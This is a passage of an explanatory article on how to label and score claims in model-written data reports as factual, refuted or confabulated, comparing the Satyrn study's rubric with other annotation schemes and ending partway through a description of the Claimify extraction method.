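# Scoring the factual accuracy of model-written reports: factual, refuted and confabulated claims

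## The three labels and where they come from

Language models can write reports from data, such as a ranking of US states by the size of their wildfires or an account of how poverty in a county changed over ten years. To measure the accuracy of such a report, an evaluator can split it into separate claims, compare each claim with the data, and label it factual, refuted or confabulated. Suppose the data contain one fact: the median wildfire in Oregon burned 280 acres. A report might then include any of these sentences:

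- "The median wildfire in Oregon burned 280 acres." The data support this claim, so it is factual.
- "The median wildfire in Oregon burned 820 acres." The data contradict this claim, so it is refuted.
- "Dry summers cause most of Oregon's wildfires." The data contain nothing about causes, so this claim is confabulated, even if it happens to be true.

Sterbentz, Barrie and colleagues (2024) used the labels in this form in *SATYRN* to test a Northwestern University system of the same name, which writes reports from databases. The Oregon figure comes from one of their examples.

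### What the terms mean

A report in the Satyrn study is a few paragraphs about one subject, such as a state, a judge or a school district. A claim is an assertion of truth that involves "some retrieval or analytic processing of information" from the data. Oregon's figure of 280 acres is one claim and its rank of fourth among the fifty states is another, even when both appear in one sentence. Titles, transitions and broad introductions are not claims.

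The evidence is the material that an annotator, the person or model that assigns the labels, checks each claim against. In the Satyrn study, the evidence is a fact list, which is a set of plain sentences that a program computes from the database. The list for Oregon has nine sentences, which include the state's median fire size, its rank, the three states with the largest fires, and the average across all states.

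A claim is factual if it appears in the fact list, or if the annotator can infer it from the list by what Sterbentz and colleagues call an "unambiguous analytic process", such as subtraction. For example, the list gives 280 acres for Oregon and 158.82 acres as the average of the state medians, so a claim that Oregon is about 121 acres above that average is factual, even though 121 isn't in the list. A claim is refuted if a listed fact contradicts it, or if the same kind of calculation shows it to be wrong. A claim that Oregon's figure is "more than double the average" would be refuted, because twice 158.82 is 317.64, which is more than 280.

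A confabulated claim is best read as one that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. The published definition covers a claim that the model did not pull directly from the facts "or" did not infer from them. Taken literally, that would include every refuted claim and every factual claim that rests on a calculation, but the rubric, the instruction sheet for the annotators, makes the three categories mutually exclusive. The rubric classes definitions that the model supplied itself, opinions and recommendations as confabulated. For example, the Oregon report ends by advising the state to continue its fire prevention efforts, and none of the nine facts bears on that advice.

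A claim's label depends on the evidence the annotator has. For example, an annotator who has only the 280-acre fact must label the claim that Alaska's median wildfire is larger than Oregon's as confabulated. The full list gives 969 acres for Alaska, so an annotator who has it would label the same claim factual.

### How the Satyrn study worked

Satyrn separates data analysis from writing. A user submits a structured request with the type of report, its subject, the quantity of interest and any filters. A template, called a blueprint, specifies the information that this type of report needs. The program turns each item into a database query, runs it, and inserts the result into a prewritten sentence. The same request always produces the same queries. A language model then receives the finished sentences, with an instruction to write a report using only those facts.

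The study used three report blueprints. A ranking report places its subject among its peers, a time-over-time report compares two dates, and a comparative benchmark report measures the subject against a target value. The blueprints were applied to eight domains: healthcare, environmental sustainability, urban housing, criminal justice, education, the courts, socioeconomic data and business. The wildfire dataset alone holds 2.3 million records. The study covered 200 reports containing over 3,200 claims.

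For comparison, the study also included reports from three systems other than the standard version of Satyrn: GPT-4 with no data; Code Interpreter, an OpenAI tool in which GPT-4 writes and runs its own code on data files; and a variant of Satyrn that gave the language model raw tables instead of sentences. Two authors evaluated each report, using Satyrn's fact lists as the evidence for every system. This could have favoured Satyrn, so when a competing system's report disagreed with the list, the authors checked the data by hand. The language models date from 2023, so the study's error rates are no guide to those of current models, but the definitions of the labels do not depend on the models used.

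### Why separate the two kinds of error

Separating refuted claims from confabulated ones helps an evaluator see what to repair, which an accuracy figure based only on the number of supported claims does little to show. A refuted claim suggests that the model misread or miscalculated from information that was available, so better analysis may fix it. If the claim is confabulated, the model probably lacked the information and filled the gap itself, and the remedy is to put more facts in the prompt or a firmer instruction to leave gaps alone.

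The comparison systems in the Satyrn study fit this account. GPT-4 without data confabulated 42 percent of its claims, and the evidence refuted 11 percent. Code Interpreter confabulated 9 percent, and the evidence refuted 34 percent. Sterbentz and colleagues explain that GPT-4 without data had no source to draw on, while Code Interpreter had the data but often failed to derive the right values from them.

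Two systems can also have the same accuracy but different faults. *Fact and Fluency*, an undated, anonymous conference submission on the same Northwestern laboratory's website, applies nearly identical definitions to 194 reports by GPT-4 and a smaller model, StableBeluga-2. For both models, 84 percent of claims were factual. GPT-4 had 15 percent confabulated and 1 percent refuted, while StableBeluga-2 had 9 percent confabulated and 7 percent refuted. This was partly because GPT-4 tended to end its reports by placing the results in a wider context. For example, the last sentence of a report on Californian wildfires stressed "the need for effective fire management strategies". An editor could remove much of this material by cutting final paragraphs, but that would not fix a wrong number in the middle of the text.

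The label records how a claim relates to the evidence, but the cause of an error has to be inferred. For example, 11 percent of the unaided GPT-4's claims were refuted, even though it had no data to misread. Presumably it guessed wrong about quantities that the fact list happened to cover. With a shorter list, some of those guesses would have counted as confabulated. It is therefore worth reading a sample of the claims behind each percentage before deciding what went wrong.

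The distinction between refuted and confabulated claims is older than the Satyrn labels. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) trace it to early surveys of text generation, which separated "intrinsic" hallucinations that contradict the source from "extrinsic" ones that add information a reader cannot verify from it. Current benchmarks still use the distinction. *ClaimDB* (2026), which tests whether models can check claims against databases, has separate categories for claims that the database contradicts and claims that it cannot settle.

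### True to the data and true of the world

The label "factual" can mislead, because it means only that a claim agrees with the evidence, not that the evidence is true. *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of errors in scientific text, follows the usual terminology in defining factuality as agreement with real-world facts and faithfulness as strict consistency with the source, whatever the real-world facts are. By these definitions, the Satyrn labels measure faithfulness.

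One of the study's own fact lists shows that a claim labeled factual may be untrue. The list ranks 538 US regions by their highest monthly average rent and puts Glenwood Springs, Colorado, first at $28,465.28. Key West, Florida, is second at $4,789.68. A rent nearly six times that of the next region looks like an error in the source data. A report that repeats the figure would still be making a factual claim, and if a model replaced it with the correct one, the annotator would have to mark the correction refuted. Sterbentz and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that Satyrn can produce a report from flawed data and that the user is responsible for verifying the data.

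Confabulated claims can also be true. The comparative benchmark reports include a standard deviation, and the published prompts describe the readers as educated but possibly unfamiliar with technical terms, so a model might reasonably add a sentence explaining what a standard deviation is. Under the rubric, that sentence is confabulated even if it is accurate, because the definition is not in the fact list. The authors give this example when they remark that "not all confabulations are bad". They still prefer not to rely on the model for definitions, which may be inadequate or imprecise, and they take such a claim as a sign that the fact list should have included the definition.

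Some kinds of report, such as financial analysis, would be of little use if they made no claims beyond what their source supports. *AnalysisBank* (2026) describes a system for writing financial reports and includes a human audit of 564 claims. With the stronger of two underlying models, the source contradicted only 4.7 percent of the system's claims. But the auditors could not verify between 61 and 69 percent of its novel claims, those that went beyond the input, from the source alone. This share is not an error rate, but someone has to check those claims against other evidence or accept them on trust.

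### Other meanings of "confabulation"

*Fact and Fluency* avoids the more common word "hallucination" because it already had several definitions, none of which matched the paper's own. In medicine, "confabulation" refers to false accounts that a patient gives to fill gaps in memory, with no intention to deceive. Writers on language models have taken up different parts of that idea, so "confabulation" now has several definitions too.

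NIST, the US standards agency, uses "confabulation" most broadly. In the generative AI profile of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the term covers confidently presented content that is erroneous or false. It also covers output that diverges from the prompt or other input, or that contradicts the model's earlier statements. The claim about the 820-acre wildfire would be a confabulation under this definition, although a Satyrn annotator would label it refuted.

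*Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) is closer to the Satyrn procedure because it compares a model-written autobiography with the documented record of the person's life. It classed 12 of 366 days as verified and 19 as contradicted. But its list of recurring fabrications mixes nonexistent children with misattributed facts about education and medical treatment, which the Satyrn labels are meant to separate.

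Wang and colleagues reserve "confabulation" for text that is fluent and plausible but scientifically wrong. They built their 1,001 test items by altering good answers from a moderated science forum, for example by changing "your DNA" to "your RNA" in a passage on how cells replicate. Checked against the original answer, that altered claim would be labeled refuted. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, defines confabulation in almost the opposite way, as content that falls outside the range of plausible answers, such as an invented institution or mechanism. The paper puts wrong answers that share the vocabulary and form of the right one, such as Sydney for Canberra as the capital of Australia, in a separate category of factual error.

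Two further definitions depend on how a model answers a repeated question. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses "confabulation" for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model given identical instructions and asked for the target of the drug Sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D. The paper's detection method samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy across the groups, which is higher when the answers differ more in meaning. It needs no reference data, but it cannot catch an error that the model makes every time, for instance because it learned a common misconception in training. The paper's definition of confabulation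 excludes such consistent errors.

Kim and colleagues reserve "confabulation" for consistent errors. To test for consistency, they vary the wording of a question, the instructions and the settings that control how the model samples words. If any version produces the correct answer, they call the original error a "semantic illusion". It is a confabulation only if every version produces a wrong answer and the model never expresses uncertainty. The Sotorasib error is a confabulation by the 2024 definition and a semantic illusion by the 2026 one, although Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. The Satyrn label depends on neither test, because an annotator can assign it from a single report and its evidence without questioning the model further.

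## Choosing the evidence and the set of labels

Before annotation starts, the evaluator has to choose the evidence annotators will check claims against and the labels they can assign. Both choices change what the final percentages mean, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing them.

### How wide the evidence should be

Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, paid three people who followed basketball to find the errors in computer-written reports of games. One example sentence gives the Phoenix Suns' next game as away against the Boston Celtics, but the system that wrote it had no data about the next game. An annotator who has only the system's data must label the claim confabulated, while one who can look up the schedule will find that the Suns next played at home against the Sacramento Kings and label it refuted.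 If the system had guessed the right opponent and venue, the annotator with the schedule would have labeled the claim factual.

The narrowest kind of evidence is a short, closed fact list like Satyrn's. Annotators can check a claim against it quickly, and because they all read the same sentences, they can't disagree because one of them searched harder. A fact list also suits a model that was told to use only those facts. However, it can't settle many claims that other data could. The Oregon list doesn't give the median wildfire size for Texas or Florida, so a claim that one is larger than the other is confabulated, even though the underlying database could settle it.

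Using the whole database removes that problem for any claim that can be checked with a query. But an annotator has to write the query and decide which years and records a loosely worded claim refers to. Two annotators may decide differently, and either may make a mistake in the query.

For a report that cites documents, those documents are the natural evidence. *Overview of the SciHal25 Shared Task on Hallucination Detection for Scientific Content* (Li, Palfi and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition built on answers from Scopus AI, Elsevier's research assistant. Each answer draws on up to 20 abstracts of scientific papers, and annotators checked its claims against those abstracts. This tests whether the citations support the text. However, a claim can count as unverifiable when the full paper supports it but the abstract leaves it out. Documents can also disagree, so the guidelines need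 a rule for conflicts. In this competition, a claim counted as supported only if at least one passage supported it and no other passage contradicted it.

The broadest option is to let annotators use any reliable source, as Thomson and Reiter did. They argue that this is closer to what users want. It is also easier for annotators who know the subject, because they don't have to check whether a fact they already know was in the system's input. For example, the data may record that the Memphis Grizzlies played at home without naming the city. A report that places the game in Memphis is almost certainly right, since home games elsewhere are rare, but a strict comparison with the data would always count it as an error. Allowing any reliable source also lets annotators judge systems that had different inputs by the same standard.

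This approach is expensive. Checking one 300-word story cost about $30 in payments and fees and took half an hour of a researcher's time. It also leaves the third label almost unused, with only six of the 418 errors in 21 stories categorised as "not checkable". An invented claim about the next game and a misread score from the last one are both marked as wrong, so the evaluator cannot tell refuted claims from confabulated ones, a distinction that helps to locate the fault.

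### Searching a large source, and checking in two passes

When there is too much evidence to read in full, a claim can look confabulated because the annotator missed relevant evidence. In *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), annotators checked 185,445 short claims against the introductory sections of Wikipedia pages. Their guidelines suggested spending at most two to three minutes on each claim, and they found 72 percent of the relevant sentences that expert annotators found without a suggested time limit.

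Most of the missed sentences probably made no difference to the labels. For the claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert added 34 sentences of evidence, mostly film credits, when one would have been enough. In the researchers' own check of 227 examples, only four had the wrong label. But when an annotator has found no evidence, a single missed sentence can mean that the correct label is "supported" or "refuted" rather than "not enough information". *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) describes a partial remedy in which the organisers took evidence that competing systems had retrieved but the dataset lacked, had it annotated, and added it to the test set. With open evidence, a claim counts as confabulated when the annotators' search found nothing, so an evaluator can at least record where they searched and for how long.

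Evaluators can also check summaries against the source first and against wider evidence afterwards. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) did this in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, using one-sentence summaries that four systems and the BBC's own journalists wrote for 500 BBC articles. In the first pass, annotators marked anything that the article didn't support. In the second, they checked the 1,869 machine-written summaries with unsupported content using Wikipedia and Google as well. For the best system, 26.9 percent of summaries were faithful to the article, and another 7.8 percent went beyond it but proved true in the second pass. Over 90 percent of the content that the systems added from outside the article was wrong.

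The journalists' summaries show why the first pass can mislead on its own. By its standard, 77 percent of them contained unsupported material, compared with 73 to 79 percent for the four systems. The journalists had included background that wasn't in the rest of the article, and the researchers presumed that background was true.

For model-written reports, the same procedure would label every claim against the data, then search more widely for evidence only on the confabulated ones. This keeps refuted and confabulated claims separate and reduces the searching required. The systems in the BBC study are much older than current language models, so the share of confabulated claims that turn out to be false has to be measured again.

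### Using one system's fact list to judge the others

Satyrn's fact lists were convenient evidence for every system's reports. The prompts for the comparison systems asked for the same items the lists contain, such as the subject's value, its rank and the top three, so the lists covered most of what any report was supposed to include.

But Satyrn's language model could score well just by copying those sentences accurately. And if one of Satyrn's queries was wrong, a correct figure from Code Interpreter would appear refuted.

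Sterbentz and colleagues' manual check against the data could confirm such a figure. Under the rubric, annotators should also verify any claim about a trend by hand.

However, the hand check happens only when a report disagrees with the list. If Satyrn's query is wrong and its report repeats the wrong figure, the report and the list agree, so the claim passes as factual and nobody looks at the data. It is also unclear whether a true figure missing from the list would have counted as a disagreement. An evaluator who has to use one system's output as evidence could reduce the problem by checking a random sample of the claims that agree with it, or by asking someone else to write the queries independently.

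### Faults in the evidence

The appendix to the Satyrn paper contains two fact lists with apparent faults, which arise at different stages. The first list covers Lake County, Illinois, where the poverty rate fell by 24.71 percent between 2010 and 2020, while the average rate across all the counties compared fell by 16.69 percent. The list ends with the claim that Lake County's change is "greater than for all other Countys".

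The query behind that sentence only compared the sizes of the two changes, ignoring the minus signs, to test whether 24.71 was greater than 16.69. It didn't look up the change in any other individual county, so some of them may have had a larger fall. The mistake is in the prewritten sentence into which Satyrn inserts its results, so it presumably recurs in other reports of the same type.

If a report repeated the sentence, the claim would count as factual under the list, although the calculation doesn't support it. If a report correctly named a county with a larger fall, that claim would seem to be refuted. The authors' hand check could correct the second label if the report came from one of the comparison systems, but the first label would never trigger the check. The GPT-4 report in the appendix avoids the problem by comparing Lake County with the average. The simplest remedy is to read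 each template beside its query before annotation and reword the sentence, in this case to "greater than the change in the average across all counties".

The second fault, the listed rent of $28,465.28 a month for Glenwood Springs, seems to be in the source data. A few luxury homes are unlikely to explain it, because the rent index uses only listings from the 40th to the 60th percentile.

One bad value can also affect several facts. In the same list, the rent in Los Angeles is $25,541.80 below the highest, which is correct arithmetic on a doubtful number. The list gives the average across 538 regions as $1,525.17, but without Glenwood Springs it would be about $1,475. The model's report on Los Angeles repeats all of these figures from the list. Checking them by hand against the database wouldn't help, since the database presumably contains the same rent for Glenwood Springs.

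If annotators correct a rent like this after the model has written its report, they will mark the model down for faithfully using the data it received. If they leave it alone, the score will overstate how far a reader can trust the report. It is probably best to label the claim against the evidence the model had and record the data fault separately. Sorting each column and checking its highest and lowest values before generating any reports would catch many such faults.

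Incomplete evidence can also make a sensible report look wrong. *Faithful Low-Resource Data-to-Text Generation through Cycle Training* (Wang, Collins and colleagues, 2023) evaluates text that models generate from data records. One record gives the length of a locomotive as 17068.8, with no unit, so strictly any unit in the generated text is unsupported. The researchers therefore let annotators consult reference texts that people had written from the same data, which give the length in millimetres. A generated sentence with "millimeters" was then acceptable, while one with "meters", which would make the locomotive 17 kilometres long, counted as an error. This makes the labels more sensible, but the evidence now includes whatever the writers of the reference texts knew or assumed.

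### Two labels or three

The simplest scheme has two labels, one for claims that the evidence supports and one for everything else. *TRUE* (2022), which re-evaluates methods of measuring factual consistency, reduces FEVER's three labels to two by marking supported claims "consistent" and both refuted claims and those without enough information "inconsistent". Datasets with different schemes can then be pooled, and annotators don't have to decide the kind of error. But two labels would have hidden a difference in the Satyrn study, where the errors of GPT-4 without data were mostly confabulated and those of Code Interpreter were mostly refuted.

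FEVER's labels, "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information", correspond closely to factual, refuted and confabulated. The line between refuted and confabulated is hard to draw. For example, Thorne and colleagues told their annotators to choose "not enough information" for the claim "Shakira is Canadian" when the only evidence was a sentence describing her as a Colombian singer, though many people would call the claim refuted. They chose this rule because a person can hold two citizenships and annotators weren't supposed to use their own knowledge of the world. A sentence reporting that Shakira had been denied Canadian citizenship would have been enough to refute the claim.

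The Satyrn rubric has no comparable rule for indirect contradictions and only requires an "unambiguous analytic process". This requirement is usually enough for numbers, since 820 acres and 280 acres can't both be the median. For claims about people, causes or categories, the guidelines should include a few worked examples like the one about Shakira.

Maynez and colleagues also divided errors into two kinds, but by where the material came from. They called an error intrinsic if it misuses material from the source document, and extrinsic if it brings in material from elsewhere. For example, one system described Sadiq Khan as the "former London mayor" in a summary of an article that mentions both Khan and the office of mayor. This error is intrinsic because it misuses material from the article, but a Satyrn annotator would label it confabulated because the article neither supports nor contradicts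 the claim that Khan had held the office.

Later authors, including Li and colleagues, describe intrinsic hallucinations as contradicting the source. An evaluator therefore can't treat published rates of intrinsic error as rates of refuted claims without checking which definition the study used. Maynez and colleagues suggest that intrinsic errors, under the original definition, come from a poor understanding of the document, and that extrinsic errors come from generating likely text without using the document.

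### Finer sets of labels

Extra labels can separate confabulated claims that are true from those that are false. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) uses four labels for the names and other entities in a summary: non-hallucinated, factual hallucination, non-factual hallucination and intrinsic hallucination. Separating true from false claims helps when the unsupported material might be useful, such as a correct definition of standard deviation. It requires a second body of evidence, because the source document can't be used to check whether an addition is true.

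Another approach is to label the part of the sentence that is wrong. Thomson and Reiter's categories are incorrect number, incorrect named entity, incorrect word, context error, not checkable and other. Numbers accounted for 184 of the 418 errors and names for 105. Developers can use this breakdown to decide which errors to work on and to find gaps in automated checks. Thomson and Reiter tested an existing accuracy metric against their annotations and found that it caught 34 percent of the number errors and 39 percent of the name errors, but could not detect the other types.

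Context errors are a useful category because a claim-by-claim check can easily miss them. In one example, the sentence "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points" follows a sentence about the leading scorer for the Memphis Grizzlies. Thomas did score 15 points, but for the other team. An annotator who checks the claim on its own will label it factual, although a reader of the paragraph will wrongly believe that Thomas scored for Memphis.

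Labeling errors by type also requires annotators to decide which words are wrong. Suppose a report credits the basketball player Lou Williams with 30 points and 6 rebounds, when those figures belong to Solomon Hill. An annotator could mark two wrong numbers or one wrong name. Thomson and Reiter tell annotators to choose the option with fewer errors, which here is the one wrong name. A Satyrn annotator would probably count two refuted claims, so error totals from the two methods aren't comparable.

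Wang, Collins and colleagues counted errors without labelling the correct claims. Annotators recorded factual errors, which contradict the input, and hallucination errors, which can't be inferred from it. These match refuted and confabulated claims. The annotators also counted the input facts that the text didn't try to express. Labels on claims can't capture such omissions, so a report that leaves out most of its data can still have perfect accuracy. The researchers divided each count by the number of input facts, which avoids having to split correct text into claims. The resulting error rates are per input fact, so they don't measure the share of a report's claims that are true.

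The SciHal competition used both a coarse set of three labels and a fine set of eight, so comparing them can show the drawbacks of the extra detail. The coarse labels are entailment, contradiction and unverifiable. The fine set divides unverifiable claims into related and unrelated ones, and contradictions into five types: a wrong entity, a wrong number, an opposite meaning, missing information and misinterpretation.

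A second expert also labelled the harder half of the claims, where the first expert had disagreed with a language model. The two experts agreed on 55 percent of the coarse labels and 44 percent of the fine ones. Agreement would presumably have been higher over the whole dataset, but some of the fine labels still seem close to unusable. The first expert chose "missing information" 105 times and the second 79 times, but they chose it for the same claim only four times. Numeric errors were much easier to recognise. The experts chose that label 27 and 45 times, and for the same claim 18 times.

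Annotators applied even the coarse labels inconsistently. *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection* (Schopf, Vladika and colleagues, 2025) describes the entry that won the three-label part of the competition. The team found very similar claims with different labels in the data. If a claim included information that wasn't in the abstracts, annotators had sometimes called it a contradiction and sometimes unverifiable, with almost the same written justification. One possible reason is that SciHal's broad definition of contradiction includes overstatement and the omission of an important condition, and both can be hard to tell apart from going beyond the source.

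### One error under seven schemes

An example from Wang, Collins and colleagues' annotation guide shows how much the choice of evidence and labels matters. Three of the five input facts are about Liselotte Grschebina, who had Israeli nationality and died in Petah Tikva, Israel. The other two give Israel's population density and official name. The generated text says that Grschebina was born in Israel. A separate record in the guide gives her birthplace as Karlsruhe, Germany, but the model didn't have that record. The guide classes the claim as a hallucination error. The other labels in the table come from applying each scheme's definitions, using only the five facts unless the scheme calls for outside evidence.

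| Scheme | Label for "born in Israel" | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sterbentz and colleagues | Confabulated | The five facts give no birthplace |
| *TRUE* | Inconsistent | The facts do not support the claim |
| Thorne and colleagues | Not enough information | Nationality does not settle where someone was born |
| Maynez and colleagues | Probably intrinsic | "Israel" comes from the input but is misused |
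| Wang, Collins and colleagues | Hallucination error | The claim adds information without contradicting the input |
| Li and colleagues | Unverifiable (related) | The facts are about the same person but omit the birthplace |
| Thomson and Reiter | Incorrect named entity | Outside sources would give Karlsruhe |

If the evaluator adds the Karlsruhe record to the evidence, the Satyrn and FEVER labels change to refuted. The hallucination error becomes a factual error, and the SciHal label becomes a contradiction with a wrong entity. The labels from *TRUE*, Maynez and colleagues, and Thomson and Reiter stay the same. An evaluator who expects the evidence to grow during a project should therefore note which version of the evidence each annotator used, particularly with a scheme that separates refuted from confabulated claims.

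### Errors of interpretation

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM on a journalist's task and found a different pattern of errors from the wrong names, dates and numbers that many error categories assume. They collected 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States, including 150 news articles and 145 legal documents. They then asked the tools five questions, ranging from a request for the main arguments to one for specific testimony with page numbers. One researcher reviewed the 40 responses sentence by sentence.

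Twelve of the responses contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40 percent for ChatGPT and Gemini and 13 percent for NotebookLM, which attaches citations to its answers. These rates are rough because the study had one topic, one annotator and few responses, and the tools date from the summer of 2025. The types of error are more informative. The researcher started with an existing set of categories, such as wrong numbers and confused dates, but put almost every error under "miscellaneous". The errors included several invented quotations and one wrongly expanded acronym, and most of the rest were overconfident interpretations of two kinds.

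In the first kind, the tool described a document in a way its text didn't support, for example by saying an article was written for a general audience. Under the Satyrn rubric, such a claim is confabulated, since the evidence neither supports nor contradicts it. In SciHal, it would be labeled related but unverifiable.

The second kind, which Hagar and colleagues call attribution drift, is harder to label. In one example, a senator's opinion at a hearing became a plain statement about the dangers of TikTok. The document supports only the claim that the senator said this, though a hurried annotator might find the words there and label the statement factual. Unless another document settles whether TikTok is dangerous in that way, the statement is confabulated. A SciHal annotator could reasonably label it a misinterpretation, which counts as a contradiction, because it is stronger than its source.

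The three-label scheme can therefore cover both kinds of error, but it groups them with accurate definitions and harmless closing remarks. For reports based on testimony, interviews or news articles, the evaluator could keep the three main labels and add a tag for confabulated claims that have lost their attribution. The guidelines would also need to state that evidence that someone holds an opinion doesn't make the opinion factual. Trying the labels on a few reports before the full annotation is worthwhile, because Hagar and colleagues identified the categories they needed only after most of their errors had ended up under "miscellaneous".

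## Dividing a report into claims

A report's score is a share of its claims, so it depends on how many claims the annotators find. Two annotators can agree about every fact in a report and still give it different scores because they divided the text differently. To prevent this, Sterbentz and colleagues' rubric for the Satyrn study includes rules for counting claims as well as definitions of the labels. The table gives the main rules, with invented examples.

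| Kind of text | How to count it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| List | One claim per item | "Alaska, Nevada and Idaho have the largest fires" (three claims) |
| Several levels of detail | One claim per level | "The fire began at 3 p.m. on August 5" (two claims) |
| Range | Usually one claim | "State medians run from 62 to 969 acres" |
| Quantifier, such as "all" or "none" | One claim | "Every state had a wildfire" |
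| Trend | One claim, which the annotator checks by hand | "Fires grew larger over the decade" |
| Order or superlative | Counts as a claim | "Alaska ranks first" |
| Statement about the report | Counts as a claim | "This report compares 50 states" |
| Title, transition or broad introduction | Not a claim | "To put this in perspective" |

Annotators also ignore subjective qualifiers. If a report has a value "greatly" increasing, they check only whether it increased.

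The rules leave some cases open. They separate a date from a time, but it isn't clear whether a day, month and year are one date or three levels of detail. A range usually counts as one claim, although either end can be wrong on its own. Some sentences fall under two conflicting rules. When GPT-4 wrote about poverty in Lake County without data, it began by announcing an overview of the changes from 2010 to 2020. This sentence counts as a claim under the rule for statements about the report, but the rule for broad introductions excludes it. The rubric leaves doubtful cases to the annotator's judgment, so a new project should write down each decision and apply it to every later report.

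### The opening of the Oregon report

The first two paragraphs of the Oregon wildfire report show how much one decision can matter. Under the counting rules, they contain at least seven claims:

1. Oregon ranks fourth for median fire size.
2. This puts it in the top tier of states.
3. There are 50 states.
4. Oregon's median fire size is 280 acres.
5. The national average is 158.82 acres.
6. Oregon's figure is larger than that average.
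7. Oregon's fires tend to be larger than those in most other states.

An annotator could label all seven claims factual. "Top tier" is vague, but ranking fourth out of fifty reasonably supports it. The last claim follows from the ranking, because only three states have a larger median.

However, the first sentence also describes Oregon as "known for its diverse landscapes". One annotator might skip this as part of the introduction, while another might count it as a claim and label it confabulated, since none of the nine facts is about landscapes. If it is counted, seven of the passage's eight claims are factual, and its accuracy falls from 100 to 87.5 percent. The effect is smaller over a whole report. Reports in the Satyrn study averaged about 16 claims, so one extra confabulated claim would lower a perfect score by about six points. That is twice the gap between the best and worst of the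 three language models that wrote from Satyrn's sentences.

The fifth claim has a different problem. The figure of 158.82 acres is the average of 50 state medians, so every state counts equally, however many fires it had. Most readers would take a "national average" to cover all the fires in the country. For example, if one state has 1,000 fires of 10 acres each and another has 10 fires of 1,000 acres each, the average of the two medians is 505 acres, but the average fire is about 20 acres.

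If the annotator accepts "national average" as shorthand for the average state median, claims 5 and 6 are factual. If the phrase has its ordinary meaning, both are confabulated, because the fact list contains no national average, and only five of the passage's eight claims are factual. The wording is partly excusable, because the study's published prompts include an instruction to use "more natural terms" for the groups in the data. But a reader who quoted 158.82 acres as the size of an average American wildfire would be misusing the figure, so the stricter reading seems better. The evaluator could settle such cases in advance by listing acceptable paraphrases for each fact, which here would include "the average of the state medians" but not "the national average".

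### A rule for opinions and definitions

The landscapes phrase is hard to classify because two of the rubric's instructions conflict. A claim must by definition involve some retrieval or analysis of information from the data, which excludes opinions, recommendations and definitions that the model supplied itself. Yet the rubric also requires annotators to label these confabulated, and only claims can be labeled. For example, the report's closing advice that Oregon continue its fire prevention efforts would not be counted under the definition, but would lower the score if labeled confabulated.

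The conflict goes away if the scorer decides what counts as a claim from the report alone, before looking at the evidence, and then uses the evidence only to label each claim. Any statement that a reader could accept or reject is a claim, including advice and definitions, but titles, transitions and announcements of the topic are not. Under this rule, the landscapes phrase and the closing advice are both confabulated claims.

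Counting advice and definitions as claims will raise the number of confabulated claims, and many of the added ones will be harmless. Annotators can tag advice and definitions so that the evaluator can calculate the score with and without them. Excluding them all would be just as consistent, but the score would then not reflect a model's habit of adding unsupported advice to its conclusions.

### Sentences, spans and smaller claims

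Other studies use different units. Hagar and colleagues reviewed chatbot answers sentence by sentence, which is quick and leaves little doubt about where a unit begins. Thomson and Reiter had annotators mark the wrong words in a text, which locates errors precisely but doesn't count the correct claims. Many automatic methods divide text more finely than the Satyrn rubric, splitting each sentence into the smallest statements they can.

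The Oregon report gives the top three states as Alaska, Nevada and Idaho, with medians of 969, 427 and 316.7 acres. If Idaho's figure were wrong and everything else were right, the result would depend on the unit:

| Unit | Number in the sentence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 1 | 0 percent correct |
| List item, as in the Satyrn rubric | 3 | 67 percent correct |
| Each state's place and size separately | 6 | 83 percent correct |
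| Marked span | Not counted | One error |

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, argued against treating whole sentences as single claims. In biographies by ChatGPT, they found an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence, and 40 percent of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. They therefore used "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information. They split the text with a language model, had annotators correct the split, and had other annotators label each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant to the request.

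The score is the share of atomic facts that Wikipedia supports, and every fact has equal weight. The published percentages imply that irrelevant facts stayed in the denominator. ChatGPT scored 58.3 percent but would have scored about 65 percent without them. Excluding irrelevant facts can therefore change the score as much as splitting the text differently.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected in *VeriScore* that such methods split everything into claims, including opinions and examples that no evidence could settle, and that they often divide sentences into too many claims. For example, SAFE, an earlier method, extracted four claims from one sentence about Napoleon's house on Saint Helena: Longwood House is a place, it is a Napoleonic museum, it is one of the best, and it is one of the best in the world. These claims overlap, so one piece of information affects the score several times.

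VeriScore instead extracts only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. Human raters preferred its claims to SAFE's 93 percent of the time, but they were asked to favour lists with little unverifiable content, which VeriScore was designed to produce. VeriScore also combines contradicted and inconclusive claims in one "unsupported" category, so an evaluator who uses its extraction method for a three-label study would have to label them separately.

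There is also no natural point at which to stop splitting claims. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) give the example of a claim that California and New York banned plastic bags. It splits easily into one claim per state, but the California claim could be split further, down to "California exists". They decided not to judge methods by how finely they split claims.

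### How Claimify extracts claims

Metropolitansky and Larson's own method, Claimify, takes a question and a model's answer and works in four steps:

1. **Splitting.** Software divides the answer into sentences and attaches neighbouring sentences as context.
2. **Selection.** A language model decides whether each sentence contains anything verifiable. It discards sentences that don't and rewrites mixed ones to keep only the verifiable part. From "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", it should drop "iconic".
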